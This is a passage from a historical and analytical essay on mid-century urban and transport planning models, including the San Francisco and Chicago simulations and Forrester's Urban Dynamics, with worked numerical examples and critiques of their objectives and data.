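The San Francisco model's builders admitted that the accuracy of their forecasts "cannot be determined with presently available data". Lowry thought this was also true, with little qualification, of the other six models he reviewed, including his own. An obvious test was to start the program in 1950 and compare its output for 1960 with the census, but that would have required an equally detailed inventory for 1950.

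The Pittsburgh model got a little further, and Crecine reported that it had been calibrated and partially validated for the metropolitan area. He still described it as developmental, and his latest version was untested. Data for small areas were incomplete, incompatible or nonexistent, and there was little data over time. In *Computer Simulation in Urban Research*, Crecine (1967) identified lack of data as the limiting factor in work on urban growth and location more generally.

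The San Francisco model also needed forecasts as inputs. Lowry tried to imagine a demographer's reaction to being asked to forecast all 114 household types for each two-year period over 18 years, a total of 1,026 numbers.

### Alonso on why detail can make forecasts worse

At the Dartmouth conference, the Berkeley planning professor William Alonso explained in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models* why adding detail might not help. A model can be wrong because it simplifies how the city works, which he called specification error, or because its inputs are inaccurate, which is measurement error. Adding variables may reduce specification error, but each extra calculation can increase measurement error.

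For a result *z* calculated from two inputs, *x* and *y*, whose errors are independent, the standard formula is

e_z² = (∂z/∂x)² e_x² + (∂z/∂y)² e_y²

Here e_x and e_y are the typical errors in the inputs, and each derivative is how much *z* changes when that input rises by one unit. Multiplying each input's error by its derivative, squaring the products, adding them and taking the square root gives the typical error in *z*. When every input has a 10 per cent error, the error in *z* depends heavily on the operation that combines them.

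| Calculation | Result | Typical error | Error as a share of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 100 | 200 | 14.1 | 7% |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 1,414 | 14% |
| 100 − 80 | 20 | 12.8 | 64% |

Errors in the data matter least in addition, because one number that is too high may offset another that is too low. They matter most in subtraction, which removes most of the quantity but leaves nearly all of the error.

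Housing shortages are differences of this kind. If 100 households want a certain kind of home and only 80 such homes exist, the shortage is 20, but with these errors the estimate might easily be 7 or 33. A program that makes landlords respond to shortages would then have them build far too little or far too much. The problem is this bad only if the errors are independent. If the census missed a tenth of both the households and the homes, the estimated shortage would be only a tenth too small.

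Even very accurate data can give poor forecasts of change. In one of Alonso's examples, two censuses accurate to about 1 per cent show a population growing from 100 to 105 in ten years. At the same growth rate, the population would reach almost 116 after another twenty years, with an error of 3.5 per cent. But a planner deciding how many homes to add needs to know the increase, which is about 11, and Alonso put the error in that at 38 per cent. The figure should be nearer 30 per cent, because the second census count is used in both the forecast and the starting population, so part of its error cancels. That is still a large error for a calculation with only two inputs.

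Alonso then compared a crude model with one that had a perfect formula but multiplied five variables together.

| Error in each variable | Crude model's error | Perfect formula's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 22% |
| 20% | 40% | 45% |

The perfect formula is more accurate than the simpler one with the better data but less accurate with the worse data. So a model should be only as complex as its data can support, and a city with poor records may get better forecasts from a simpler model. Alonso advised modellers to add variables where possible, to avoid subtracting them or raising them to powers, and to avoid long chains of calculations in which each step depends on the one before. He also advised them to spend any money for improving the data on variables that had large errors and strongly affected the result.

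He also suggested building several simple models from different data and averaging them. In his example, four crude models, each with a specification error of 40 per cent, had a combined error of 23 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a single perfect formula that used all eight variables. This works only if the crude models err in different ways. If all four ignored racial discrimination, averaging them would not remove the error they shared.

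Alonso stressed that he did not know whether urban models had already become too complex for their data. Harris asked whether feedback might keep errors from building up, and in the San Francisco model it might have done so to some extent. If the model wrongly showed a shortage and simulated too much building in one period, empty homes in the next would lower rents and discourage further building. But this feedback comes from the model's own assumptions, which may be wrong. Alonso had more confidence in keeping a model for years and correcting it as new information arrived, but this was hard because a model's main researchers typically left after one to five years.

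Brian Barber, who worked with a different model at Boston's regional planning agency, predicted that agencies would choose models with many variables despite the errors, because they had so many questions to answer. He was probably right about what agencies would do, but their need for answers did not make the answers more accurate.

### The builders' defence and Brewer's appraisal

CONSAD's own researchers, Steger and Lakshmanan, wrote in *Plan Evaluation Methodologies* that the new techniques dealt almost solely with estimating a plan's effects. They said modellers had paid little attention to setting goals, designing alternatives and judging the results, partly because those tasks were so complex. They called their own attempt to make progress on evaluation a "very sobering experience".

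It is hard to argue that either simulation had the wrong objective. The San Francisco program forecast rents and demolitions, but it did not determine whether better buildings were worth higher rents for poor tenants. The model builders could fairly say that elected officials should make that decision. But a city that bought the forecasts still had no agreed way to use them to choose a plan.

Lowry doubted the San Francisco model's value for literal forecasting but defended it as "immensely educational", because officials who ran it repeatedly with small changes would see consequences they could not easily imagine.

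But those officials would have struggled to explain any result, since even Lowry found the model builders' account of the preference lists garbled. Someone who does not understand why the output changed may be learning about the program instead of the city. Alonso noticed that modellers had first offered prediction, then ways to compare policies, and had begun to stress education only as they gained experience.

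Garry Brewer, a political scientist at RAND, was much harsher. In *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research* (1970), he complained that supporters argued for simulation "in principle" without honestly appraising how it had worked in practice. He examined two attempts to build models for policymakers and found salesmanship, technical and theoretical shortcomings, and participants with vastly different orientations.

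Brewer's book-length critique, *Politicians, bureaucrats, and the consultant* (1973), came out in the same year as Douglass Lee's broader attack on large urban models. According to DeLeon's *Problems in Urban Modeling* (1973), Brewer judged the San Francisco and Pittsburgh models on pragmatic, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds.

Much of the evidence from Lowry, Crecine and Alonso fits these headings. San Francisco's preference lists were a theoretical fault because they did not separate what people wanted from what they could get. The missing small-area figures were a technical fault. A pragmatic fault was that a planning office had to produce over a thousand population forecasts to use the program as intended. The ethical question is whether the people selling and buying the models were candid about these faults. To their credit, the San Francisco builders disclosed that they could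 not determine the model's accuracy. But Alonso saw strong pressure against candour in the big transport and land-use studies, whose researchers had spent millions of dollars and would have found it hard to report that the experiment had failed.

Brewer put only part of the blame on the consultants. His *A Book Review of New Tools for Urban Management* (1972) described a mismatch between the available tools, the weak theory and data behind them, and what policymakers needed and could understand. At a National Bureau of Standards workshop in 1977, he reported that the people who bought, built and used military models still communicated poorly.

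### Little sign of use

There is little evidence that either simulation affected what its city demolished or built. Crecine's history of the Pittsburgh model mentions its place in the renewal simulation and its partial validation, but no decision that it informed. After the San Francisco technical paper came out, Lowry joked that the model was still on its honeymoon with the data. Saul Gass, who organised the 1977 workshop, said the general impression was that many government models had been "little used nor long remembered", but his remark covered far more than these two models, so it is only weak evidence about them.

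The timing also makes it unlikely that the simulations did serious harm. By the time San Francisco's technical paper appeared, approved plans already covered much of the country's clearance. Better data or preference lists probably would not have changed that clearance.

Officials' excessive trust in the models is easier to see in their decision to buy them than in how they used them, because they paid for detailed forecasting tools before anyone had shown that the tools could forecast. This probably took money and staff time away from simpler work. A planning office could, for example, have counted the vacant low-rent homes before approving a project and recorded where the displaced families went.

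## Transport and land-use models for whole metropolitan areas

Unlike San Francisco's housing modellers, highway planners had a construction programme ready to use their forecasts. The Chicago Area Transportation Study (CATS) began in 1955 as an agreement between the Illinois, Cook County and Chicago road agencies and the federal Bureau of Public Roads. Its staff surveyed the region's travel in 1956 and published their findings, forecasts and plan between 1959 and 1962. *Past plans*, a list from CMAP, the study's successor agency, gives the plan's target year as 1980 and its main territory as Cook and DuPage counties.

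*The Chicago Area Transportation Study* (Plummer 2010), a history by a planner who spent about 40 years at the study, treats these years as the origin of the methods that metropolitan planning agencies later used nationwide. An error in Chicago's method could therefore have affected planning in other cities.

### Four steps from land use to traffic

The study's assistant director, Creighton (1958), described a method that started with future land use, estimated the trips it would generate and then worked out where those trips would go. The method became known as the four-step model, and textbooks such as *Spatial Transportation Modeling* still followed its sequence decades later.

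Suppose a suburb has 1,000 households. In the first step, trip generation, planners estimate how many trips people make, say eight per household a day, or 8,000 in all. Trip distribution then estimates where they go. If a quarter go downtown, that is 2,000 trips. Mode choice comes next: if 30 per cent of these travellers take the train, 1,400 go by car, and at 1.4 people per car they need 1,000 cars. The last step, assignment, picks the routes. The expressway takes 15 minutes and the streets take 20, so drivers start on the expressway, but as it fills and slows, some of them go back to the streets. (Chicago's planners separated out the transit riders before they estimated destinations, but the logic was similar.)

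For destinations, the study used a formula by Morton Schneider, one of its mathematicians. He assumed that a traveller considers possible destinations in order of travel time and has the same small chance, *L*, of stopping at each. If *V* destinations are closer than a given zone and the zone contains *v* more, the share of trips ending there is

e^(−LV) − e^(−L(V + v))

If *L* is 0.001 and 500 destinations are closer than a shopping district with 300 of its own, the district attracts 16 per cent of the trips. If a new expressway makes another 500 destinations quicker to reach than the district, its share falls to 10 per cent. A road could therefore change where people went as well as how they got there. Schneider also wrote the program that traced routes through the network, which took him only a month, according to the Highway Research Board conference volume.

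### The cheapest total of roads and driving

Planners need an objective as well as a traffic forecast to decide how many roads to build. The Chicago planners aimed for the lowest total cost of building the system and travelling on it, which Wesselhoft (2011) calls "minimum total cost" in *Results of the Chicago area transportation study, 1955-61*.

The study's director, Carroll, had come to this objective after finding simpler comparisons inadequate. In *The Chicago Transportation Study*, he recalled Californian research showing that a mile on an expressway was about two and a half times as efficient for drivers as a mile on city streets. But drivers also have to get to and from the expressway. If street driving costs 10 cents a mile and expressway driving 4 cents, an eight-mile trip by street costs 80 cents. Making the trip on eight miles of expressway and two miles of connecting streets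 costs 52 cents, a saving of 35 per cent rather than the 60 per cent suggested by the mile-for-mile comparison.

Studying whole trips was still not enough, because each new road changed the value of the others. In a later book, quoted on the biographical page *J. Douglas Carroll*, Creighton explains that expressways reduce traffic on parallel streets and increase it on the streets leading to them. Carroll concluded that planners had to design the network as a whole. They could add roads one at a time in the computer and calculate the savings from each. In this made-up example, every expressway costs $4 million.

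| Expressways | Savings from the last one | Total savings | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9m | $9m | $4m | $5m |
| 2 | $6m | $15m | $8m | $7m |
| 3 | $5m | $20m | $12m | $8m |
| 4 | $2m | $22m | $16m | $6m |
| 5 | $1m | $23m | $20m | $3m |
| 6 | $1m | $24m | $24m | $0 |

A city that kept building until total savings equalled total costs would build six expressways, which Carroll thought might take money from health and welfare. A city that minimised total cost would stop at three, where the net gain is largest. This rule is clearly better, but it only partly addresses his concern, because the third expressway costs $4 million and saves $5 million, and the $4 million might do more good if spent on a clinic.

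The study also left out some costs and benefits. In a 1963 article with George Haikalis, Campbell counted faster travel, fewer accidents and lower vehicle running costs as the benefits of highways and weighed them against the cost of land and construction, but left out displaced tenants' losses. Carroll believed that easier access to the rest of the region made every site more useful, but he had no way to measure this benefit, so the omissions did not all favour building more roads.

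### How the objective spaced the expressways

Imagine a square grid of expressways *z* miles apart. Doubling the spacing halves the length of expressway in each square mile, so construction costs *a*/*z*. It also makes people drive farther on slow streets before they reach an expressway, so travel costs *bz*. The total is

cost per square mile = a/z + bz

The slope of the cost with respect to the spacing *z* is −a/z² + b. Setting this to zero gives the cheapest spacing, √(a/b), which is 2 miles if *a* is 8 and *b* is 2.

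Suppose the road also causes neighbourhood losses of 10/*z*, which nobody counted. The true value of *a* is then 18, and the best spacing becomes 3 miles. This table compares the two grids with every cost included.

| Cost per square mile | 2-mile spacing | 3-mile spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Travel | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Neighbourhood losses | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Total | 13.0 | 12.0 |

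Planners who leave out the cost to neighbourhoods build 50 per cent more road. This raises the total cost by only about 8 per cent, because the total changes slowly near the best road spacing. But the loss to people living near the roads rises from 3.3 to 5, while drivers save 2.

Creighton, Schneider and Irving Hoch, the study's chief economist, published the study's own version in 1959. It made the best spacing proportional to

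√(C / (K × D × P))

Here *C* is the cost of a mile of expressway, *D* is the number of trips ending in each square mile and *P* is the share of trips long enough to use an expressway. *K* converts the travel saved into money. The formula also has a fixed multiplier that depends on the geometry of the grid.

If the other terms stay the same, quadrupling the trips per square mile halves the spacing between expressways. The formula therefore puts expressways closer together in dense districts, where each mile is also likely to take more homes. Higher land prices partly offset this by increasing *C*, but they reflect payments to owners, and displaced tenants usually received little or nothing.

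The planners knew that social costs existed. *Social And Economic Factors In Highway Location* (1966) describes a procedure, used at CATS, for considering a road's effect on the existing community when choosing its exact route. It says precise social costs are difficult to evaluate for the system as a whole, and its method at that scale relied on user costs and spacing. A neighbourhood's losses could therefore shift an expressway by a few streets, but only after the planners had decided how many expressways the region needed.

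Planners applied the rule to the proposed Crosstown Expressway, a north–south route through Chicago's West Side. They established the need for a road from congestion and trip counts, then used the rule's spacing criteria to identify possible corridors. One followed Cicero Avenue, in the area where the existing streets were least adequate.

### The traffic that new roads create

According to Batty's *Models in planning* (2001), the watchword of 1950s planners was that "traffic is a function of land use". The reverse is also true, since a fast road encourages people to live farther out. Carroll had hoped to alter the road network in the computer and see how land use adjusted. But the forecasts took land use as given and calculated the number of trips from it, so in the model a faster road could not make the same households travel more often.

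Planners call the additional driving that follows a road expansion *induced traffic*. Anthony Downs described part of the problem in 1962, the year of the Chicago plan. He argued that peak-hour traffic on a commuter expressway rises to fill it, as commuters switch from other routes, other times of day and public transport. Chicago's planners could have known about the effect, although good estimates of its size took several more decades.

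Researchers usually express induced traffic as an elasticity, the percentage increase in driving when road capacity rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 1 means traffic eventually grows by the same percentage as road capacity. In 1997, Mark Hansen and Yuanlin Huang estimated an elasticity of about 0.9 for California's metropolitan areas. Robert Cervero's 2003 estimate from Californian freeway projects was about 0.4, because he attributed more of the growth to rising population and income.

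Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011) is probably the strongest study of American interstates. Governments build roads where they expect traffic, so simply comparing cities would be misleading. Duranton and Turner therefore used differences in road capacity traceable to a 1947 highway plan, nineteenth-century railways and old exploration routes. Across 228 metropolitan areas, they estimated that a 1% increase in interstate capacity increased driving on interstates by 1.03%. The method assumes that, after adjusting for factors such as population, the historical plan and routes affect present-day driving only through the roads, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

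Induced traffic can remove most of the expected benefit of a new road. Suppose planners forecast that a road will save five minutes on each of 100,000 daily trips, a total of 500,000 minutes. The road then attracts 20,000 new trips, and the added congestion reduces the saving to one minute per trip. Existing travellers save 100,000 minutes. New travellers gain about half a minute each on average, because some of them find the trip only just worth making. That adds 10,000 minutes, so the total benefit is 110,000 minutes, or 22 per cent of the forecast.

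Ignoring induced traffic also makes an expressway grid too dense. If allowing for it halves *b* in the spacing example, the best spacing rises from 2 miles to 2.8 miles. Counting the neighbourhood losses as well raises it to 4.2 miles. The planners chose not to count those losses and misjudged how people would respond to new roads, and both errors lead to more roads.

### Forecasts, plans and what Chicago built

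Carroll assumed that the region's economy and population would grow, and thought the uncertainty was about where. Cook County's population rose by only about 2 per cent between 1960 and 1980, from 5.13 million to 5.25 million, while DuPage's more than doubled to 659,000. Travel habits changed faster. Public transport carried 33 per cent of work trips in the 1956 survey and 23 per cent in 1970, and its share of shopping trips fell from 19 per cent to under 4 per cent.

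A forecast that overestimates population growth and underestimates the shift to cars can still be right about the traffic on a road, because the first error raises the traffic estimate and the second lowers it. The same forecast could then fail badly when planners use it for a different question, such as whether to keep a bus line.

Road traffic forecasts have generally been moderately accurate. A 2020 study by Greg Erhardt and colleagues for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program compared forecasts with traffic counts for almost 1,300 projects. Traffic was about 6 per cent below the forecast on average, and the typical error in either direction was 17 per cent. However, most of the counts came soon after opening, before much of the induced traffic would have had time to appear.

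Highway economists had some warning against trusting such numbers too much. G. P. St. Clair of the Bureau of Public Roads opened a 1959 workshop, which Hoch attended, by complaining of "undue certainty" about estimates and forecasts. His remarks appear in the Highway Research Board's *Economic Analysis in Highway Programming, Location and Design* (1960), whose foreword said that economic analysis of whole road systems was "just beginning".

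The dates make it doubtful that the Chicago model decided where the expressways went. The Newberry Library, describing a 1946 map of planned expressways, notes that the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Dan Ryan expressways were open by the early 1960s, on routes somewhat different from those on the map. The Stevenson opened in 1964 on a route much like the 1946 one. Most of the clearance for these roads must therefore have been finished or well under way by the time of the 1962 plan. *Chicagoland*, a short history by the Metropolitan Planning Council, a civic group, nevertheless says the study planned much of today's highway system and followed the data even through existing neighbourhoods.

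Most of the additional grid that CATS recommended was never built. The Crosstown was the best hope for it, and according to the library, that hope almost disappeared when Mayor Richard J. Daley dropped the project. The project remained on paper for some time, but Chicago never built it. GAO's *Uncertainties Surrounding Chicago's Crosstown Expressway* (1978) reported that federal officials had withdrawn their approval of the route and design and asked for a reassessment. In 1975 they had put the cost at about $1.25 billion, excluding the 6.3-mile northern segment.

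The faulty objective probably made the plan too large, but many of the roads that correcting it would have removed were dropped anyway because of politics and cost. The oversized plan may still have done harm along the planned routes, where owners could have had trouble selling. The case that the model caused most of Chicago's expressway clearance is weak. The same fault could have mattered much more in a city that adopted the method before choosing its main corridors, but confirming this would require checking that city's records.

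### Penn-Jersey's housing market in one calculation

The Penn-Jersey Transportation Study, which covered the Philadelphia region from 1959, tried to include how transport affects where people live, which Chicago's forecasts treated as given. Britton Harris was its leading researcher. In 1960 John Herbert and Benjamin Stevens published a linear programming model of housing for the study.

The model divided the region into areas, households into groups and housing into types. For each combination, it calculated what a household could pay for the site after meeting the costs of the building and travel. It then found the arrangement with the largest total:

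maximise Σ x(i,h,k) × [b(i,h) − c(i,h,k)]

Here *x* is the number of households of group *i* in housing type *h* in area *k*, *b* is what such a household would spend on that housing, and *c* is the cost of that housing, excluding land. Every household had to have a home, and no area could use more land than it had.

Suppose there are two lots and two households, which could pay these monthly amounts for the land.

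| | Lot near downtown | Distant lot |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $50 | $45 |
| Executive | $70 | $50 |

Giving the executive the near lot and the clerk the distant one produces $115, while the opposite arrangement produces $100. The calculation also gives a range for the difference in rent. The near lot must rent for at least $5 more than the distant one, or the clerk would want it too, and at most $20 more, or the executive would prefer to move.

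This is a reasonable description of a competitive market. It would be a poor objective for a public plan, because the executive's preference counts for more partly because the executive has more money. A planner who forgot the difference could mistake a forecast of which households will outbid others for a site for advice about who should live there.

The model never became a working part of the regional plan, and the main difficulty was finding the values of *b*. Surveys could record what a family paid for its home, but not what it would have paid for the homes it did not choose. With 100 areas, 10 household groups and 10 types of housing, the model also has 10,000 unknowns in each period, which was a lot for computers of the time to handle. The study had a deadline for its highway plan, and its staff turned to simpler methods. At the 1967 Dartmouth conference, Harris still described most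 models based on households' housing preferences as not yet operational.

### Why Lowry's model lasted

Ira Lowry's *A Model of Metropolis* (1964), which Pittsburgh's renewal modellers adapted, tried to explain much less of people's behaviour. A planner could run the model with little more than the location of basic jobs, the available land, travel times and a few rates estimated from local data, without knowing what each household would bid for every home.

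The arithmetic is also easy to follow. In the earlier steelworker example, where each household led to 0.2 more, the final total is simply 1,000 / (1 − 0.2). In 1966 Robert Garin wrote the equivalent for many zones at once:

E = (I − SR)⁻¹ B

*B* lists the basic jobs in each zone, and *E* lists all the jobs. *R* distributes workers' homes among the zones, and *S* distributes the service jobs that those homes support. *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. This version leaves out Lowry's density limits, but it lets planners replace one part, such as the rule for choosing homes, without rebuilding the rest.

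Stephen Putman later developed DRAM and EMPAL from a modified Lowry model, and many North American cities used them. Marcial Echenique's MEPLAN was used in Europe and South America. By 2001 Batty considered Putman's and Echenique's work the only two serious practical efforts that had continued from the early years. Consulting companies rather than universities kept both going. Batty also noted that the models were still static, like most models of the 1960s.

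A model's long use does not show that it forecast well. Batty and Torrens (2001), in *Modelling complexity*, argued that an urban model is first truly tested when it is applied to a second city, because its builders have already adjusted it to fit the first. Few models had faced such a test. In the 1980s, one formal attempt applied several Lowry-type land-use and transport models to different places, but incompatible data and software hampered the work, and the results were inconclusive.

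### Lee's seven faults

Douglass Lee, a planning academic, declared large-scale urban modelling a failure in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973). He listed seven faults, which he called "sins". The examples in this table come from the San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Boston models and may not be the ones Lee chose.

| Lee's term | What he objected to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | One model covers too much and serves too many purposes | San Francisco's program had to handle zoning, subsidies, mortgages, building and rents |
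| Grossness | Results are too coarse for real decisions | Lowry's mile-square tracts could not show which street would lose its shops |
| Hungriness | The model needs more data than a city has | Boston's EMPIRIC model needed job counts for small areas in 1950 |
| Wrongheadedness | The equations do not represent what the builders claim | San Francisco's "preferences" partly recorded what people could afford |
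| Complicatedness | Too many parts interact for anyone to trace an error | Misplaced jobs lead to misplaced homes, then to misplaced shops |
| Mechanicalness | The computing procedure itself affects the answer | A program stops repeating its calculation too soon |
| Expensiveness | The model costs more than its answers are worth | One model took three days to conceive and two years to get working |

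Mechanicalness is the least obvious of these. In the steelworker example, stopping after three further rounds gives almost exactly the right answer. If each household led to 0.9 more instead of 0.2, the full answer would be 10,000, but three further rounds would give only 3,439. An official reading the printout could easily mistake 3,439 for a finding about the city.

Several of the faults are hard to fix together. Smaller zones, for example, make a model less coarse but require more data and money. Alonso had also shown that extra detail can make forecasts worse when the data are poor. Lee proposed instead starting with a particular policy problem and building a simple model that its users could understand.

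Lee's list of faults fits the land-use models better than the highway forecasts, because Chicago's four steps had a fairly definite purpose and produced numbers engineers could use. But the faults he lists are mostly technical and practical, and a cheap, transparent model can still have the wrong objective. The spacing formula is one line long and easy to understand, yet it left out the losses of people living in the road's path.

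### Harris's answer and later reassessments

Harris answered Lee in 1994, in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Planning Association*. He defended large models, as he had in various forms since the 1960s, by arguing that planners cannot avoid predicting the effects of their proposals. An expressway affects jobs, homes and traffic far from its route, so a study of one neighbourhood will miss many of these effects. A planner who refuses to use a regional model still makes a regional forecast, but informally and without showing the assumptions.

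Harris's argument is a good reason to want such a model, but it gives less reason to trust any particular one. It works best for comparisons where the main effects spread across a region, such as whether to build a ring road, and less well when a city could answer its question with a survey of vacant flats.

Lee contributed a retrospective to the same issue and largely stood by the criticism. Much faster computers had helped with cost and calculation but had not made models easier to understand or more relevant to decisions. The two men probably disagreed less than their titles suggest. Batty, who also wrote for the issue, later said that all its contributors, to varying degrees, had attributed the deeper difficulties to theory and policy relevance, even though practical problems had done much to keep models out of policymaking.

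Marco te Brömmelstroet, Peter Pelzer and Stan Geertman revisited the list in a 2014 commentary, *Forty Years after Lee's Requiem*. Data and computing power were far more plentiful by then, but the three researchers were still concerned about whether planners found models useful in their work. More data cannot solve that problem, since an agency can have a detailed model but nobody who can explain its results to a council.

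### Regional models in current planning

US metropolitan areas of more than 50,000 people must still prepare transport plans that look at least twenty years ahead. Where air pollution is or has recently been too high, planners generally must also forecast whether the plan will keep vehicle emissions within set limits. Regional agencies therefore still use travel models routinely in 2025 and 2026, and many of these models follow the same four steps.

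Some larger agencies now use activity-based models, which simulate each person's day instead of applying average trip rates. A parent who collects a child after work may need a car for both trips, and a model that treats the trips separately can miss this. For land use, planners in the San Francisco Bay Area and the Seattle region use UrbanSim, which simulates households moving and developers building year by year. It represents change over time more directly than Lowry's model but needs far more data.

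It is still unsettled how much road is enough, even with better models. Guerra (2024) asks in *Are US cities and regions overbuilding roadway in the post Interstate era* whether the benefits of large road projects since 1992 have outweighed their financial cost and their social and environmental harm, which is close to the question Carroll could not answer.

Since 2020 California's transportation department has also recommended a much simpler check for induced traffic, a calculator from researchers at the University of California, Davis, for many highway expansions in metropolitan areas. It uses an elasticity of 1 for interstates and 0.75 for other major roads. If a region has 1,000 lane-miles of interstate carrying 5 billion vehicle-miles a year, adding 10 lane-miles raises capacity by 1 per cent, so the calculator predicts another 50 million vehicle-miles a year. An average elasticity may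 be wrong for a particular road, but if an agency's large model predicts almost no extra driving, its planners have a discrepancy to explain before the state widens the highway.

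## Forrester's Urban Dynamics

The transport and land-use modellers tried to forecast particular regions and struggled to find enough data. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used almost no data to simulate an imaginary city and drew much bolder conclusions. His book *Urban Dynamics* (1969) argued that low-cost housing programmes made cities poorer, and that a declining city should demolish slum housing and give the land to business.

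### The engineer and the mayor

During the Second World War Forrester worked on control systems for radar antennas and gun mounts. He later led the design of an early digital computer that became the basis of North America's air defence system, and in 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school. As Forrester recalled in *The beginning of system dynamics*, managers at General Electric were puzzled that their appliance factories ran three or four shifts in some years and laid off half their workers in others. He worked through the company's hiring and inventory rules with a pencil and found that employment could swing even if orders never changed. This was the start of system dynamics, a method of simulating quantities that build up or run down over time and affect one another through feedback.

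In 1968 John Collins, who had just finished eight years as mayor of Boston, took the office next to Forrester's. Forrester wanted advisers who knew cities from experience, and Collins persuaded a group to give up their Wednesday afternoons. *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974* (Wood, 2012) describes them as property developers and businessmen who had helped Collins rebuild parts of Boston. Nearly half of the city's population had lived in areas his administration marked for renewal. Wood also found that Forrester used no empirical evidence to build the model and relied on Collins to judge its accuracy. That was a weak check, because Collins was likely to find a model convincing if it favoured clearance and business growth.

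### A city that fills up and grows old

Forrester divided businesses, homes and people into three groups each. He called these nine quantities "levels", and system dynamics researchers now usually call them stocks.

| | Newest or best paid | Middle | Oldest or worst paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | New enterprise | Mature business | Declining industry |
| Housing | Premium | Worker | Underemployed |
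| People | Managers and professionals | Labour | Underemployed |

The "underemployed" were people without work, in unskilled jobs or on the margins of the economy. In the model, businesses and homes moved into the next category as they aged. Premium housing became worker housing after about 30 years, then underemployed housing after about 50 more, and was demolished roughly 50 years after that. Businesses employed fewer people as they aged, while old homes held more people than new ones.

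Forrester's model fixed the city's land area. The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) describes the basic 250-year run. The city grew quickly for about a century until it had used its land. Construction then dropped, buildings aged, and cheap old housing attracted poor people faster than the economy created jobs. After some smaller cycles of rebuilding and decay, the city settled into stagnation.

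Migration linked the city to the rest of the country. For the underemployed, the rule was roughly

arrivals = normal arrivals × mobility × housing × public spending × jobs × housing programme

Each of the last five terms is a *multiplier*, which equals 1 under normal conditions. If plentiful housing raises arrivals by 40 per cent and scarce jobs reduce them by 30 per cent, the combined effect is 1.4 × 0.7, or 0.98, and arrivals are almost normal. Forrester set the multipliers largely by judgement. For example, the housing programme multiplier could rise from 1 to 3, so a large enough programme could triple arrivals even before counting the attraction of the homes themselves.

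### Four programmes that failed and one that worked

Forrester then simulated 50 years of each policy in the stagnant city. The Harvard Crimson gives these assumptions and results for four common programmes.

| Programme | Assumption | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation | Public jobs, or transport to jobs outside the city | More people moved into skilled work, but many more poor people arrived and taxes rose |
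| Training | 5% of the underemployed trained each year, at no cost to the city and with complete success | New arrivals cancelled out nearly all the gain, and skilled workers faced more competition |
| Outside subsidy | Money for services such as schools and health care, with no cut in local taxes | 8% more underemployed people, and 9% more of them per available job |
| Low-cost housing | Homes for 5% of the underemployed each year, paid for from outside | Less land for business, higher taxes and more people needing work |

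Shortages of land and labour kept the housing programme to an average of 2.5 per cent a year, but Forrester still judged it the most harmful of the four. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), based on his testimony to Congress, he explained that surplus housing took up land that employers could use and attracted people who needed jobs. He recommended clearing some of the old housing and encouraging businesses to use the land. The housing shortage was essential to the plan because it would stop newcomers from using up the new jobs.

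*Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Karen Jarzynka, 2006) reran the demolition half of this policy in Forrester's model, removing 5 per cent of underemployed housing a year. The underemployed population and its unemployment rate fell, and the skilled workforce grew. But the poor residents who remained lived in more crowded homes, and skilled workers fell into the underemployed group in greater numbers.

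### A toy version of the argument

Most of Forrester's argument about housing fits into one equation. This toy version is much simpler than his model. A city has *H* homes, *J* jobs and *U* workers, and people keep arriving or leaving until

(H/U) × (J/U) = 1

The left side measures the city's attractiveness, and the 1 on the right is the attractiveness of everywhere else. Solving for *U* gives √(H × J).

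| Policy | Homes | Jobs | Workers | Homes per worker | Jobs per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Build 21 homes | 121 | 100 | 110 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Build 21 homes and displace 10 jobs | 121 | 90 | 104 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Demolish 19 homes | 81 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

Attractiveness is 1 in every row because migration always brings it back there. In the second row, the extra housing exactly makes up for the scarcer jobs. The policies change the mix of advantages the city offers, but jobs per worker, the success measure, reflects only one of them. A mayor who looked only at that measure would conclude that housing harms the city and demolition helps it.

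The table also leaves out the people who move. When the city builds 21 homes, ten workers move in because the city is temporarily better than where they were living. They benefit, and so do the people in the places they left, who face less competition for homes and jobs. The city's figures include neither gain. When the city demolishes homes instead, ten workers leave, its employment figures improve, and competition increases in the places they move to.

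### What changes when there is a second city

Suppose the country consists of two such cities and 200 workers, who move until both cities are equally attractive. Only the first city changes its housing.

| First city's policy | Workers in first and second | Jobs per worker in first and second | Attractiveness of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 100 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Build 21 homes | 105 and 95 | 0.95 and 1.05 | 1.10 |
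| Demolish 19 homes | 95 and 105 | 1.06 and 0.95 | 0.90 |

Building homes still worsens the first city's employment figures, but both cities are now more attractive, since the country has more housing and the same number of jobs. Demolition improves the first city's figures while making both cities less attractive. If both cities build, nobody has a reason to move, and each keeps one job per worker.

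Forrester could still be right about housing. If the new homes also displace ten jobs, and those jobs disappear instead of moving elsewhere, attractiveness rises by only about 4 per cent. Someone who thought work mattered more than housing could reasonably oppose the programme. But to settle the question, an analyst would need to know how many jobs the country loses, which a model of a single city cannot show.

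Forrester surrounded his city with a "limitless environment", which migration could not change. This is a sensible shortcut for calculating one city's population, but a poor one for judging a policy. With a hundred cities instead of two, the 21 new homes raise attractiveness by only 0.2 per cent, but for 10,000 workers instead of 200. If attractiveness is a rough measure of welfare, the total gain is almost the same. Forrester treated an effect as zero because it was small for each person, although many people shared it.

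Forrester told Congress that urban programmes could succeed only if they eventually raised the quality of life in the whole country, but his model had no way to test whether a programme would do so.

Three years after the book came out, *Public Policy Conclusions from Urban Growth Models* (1972) compared three programmes in three models with progressively wider boundaries.

| Model | Programmes that reduced poverty |
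|---|---|
| Forrester's single city | Clearance only |
| All the country's central cities | Clearance and training, but not job provision |
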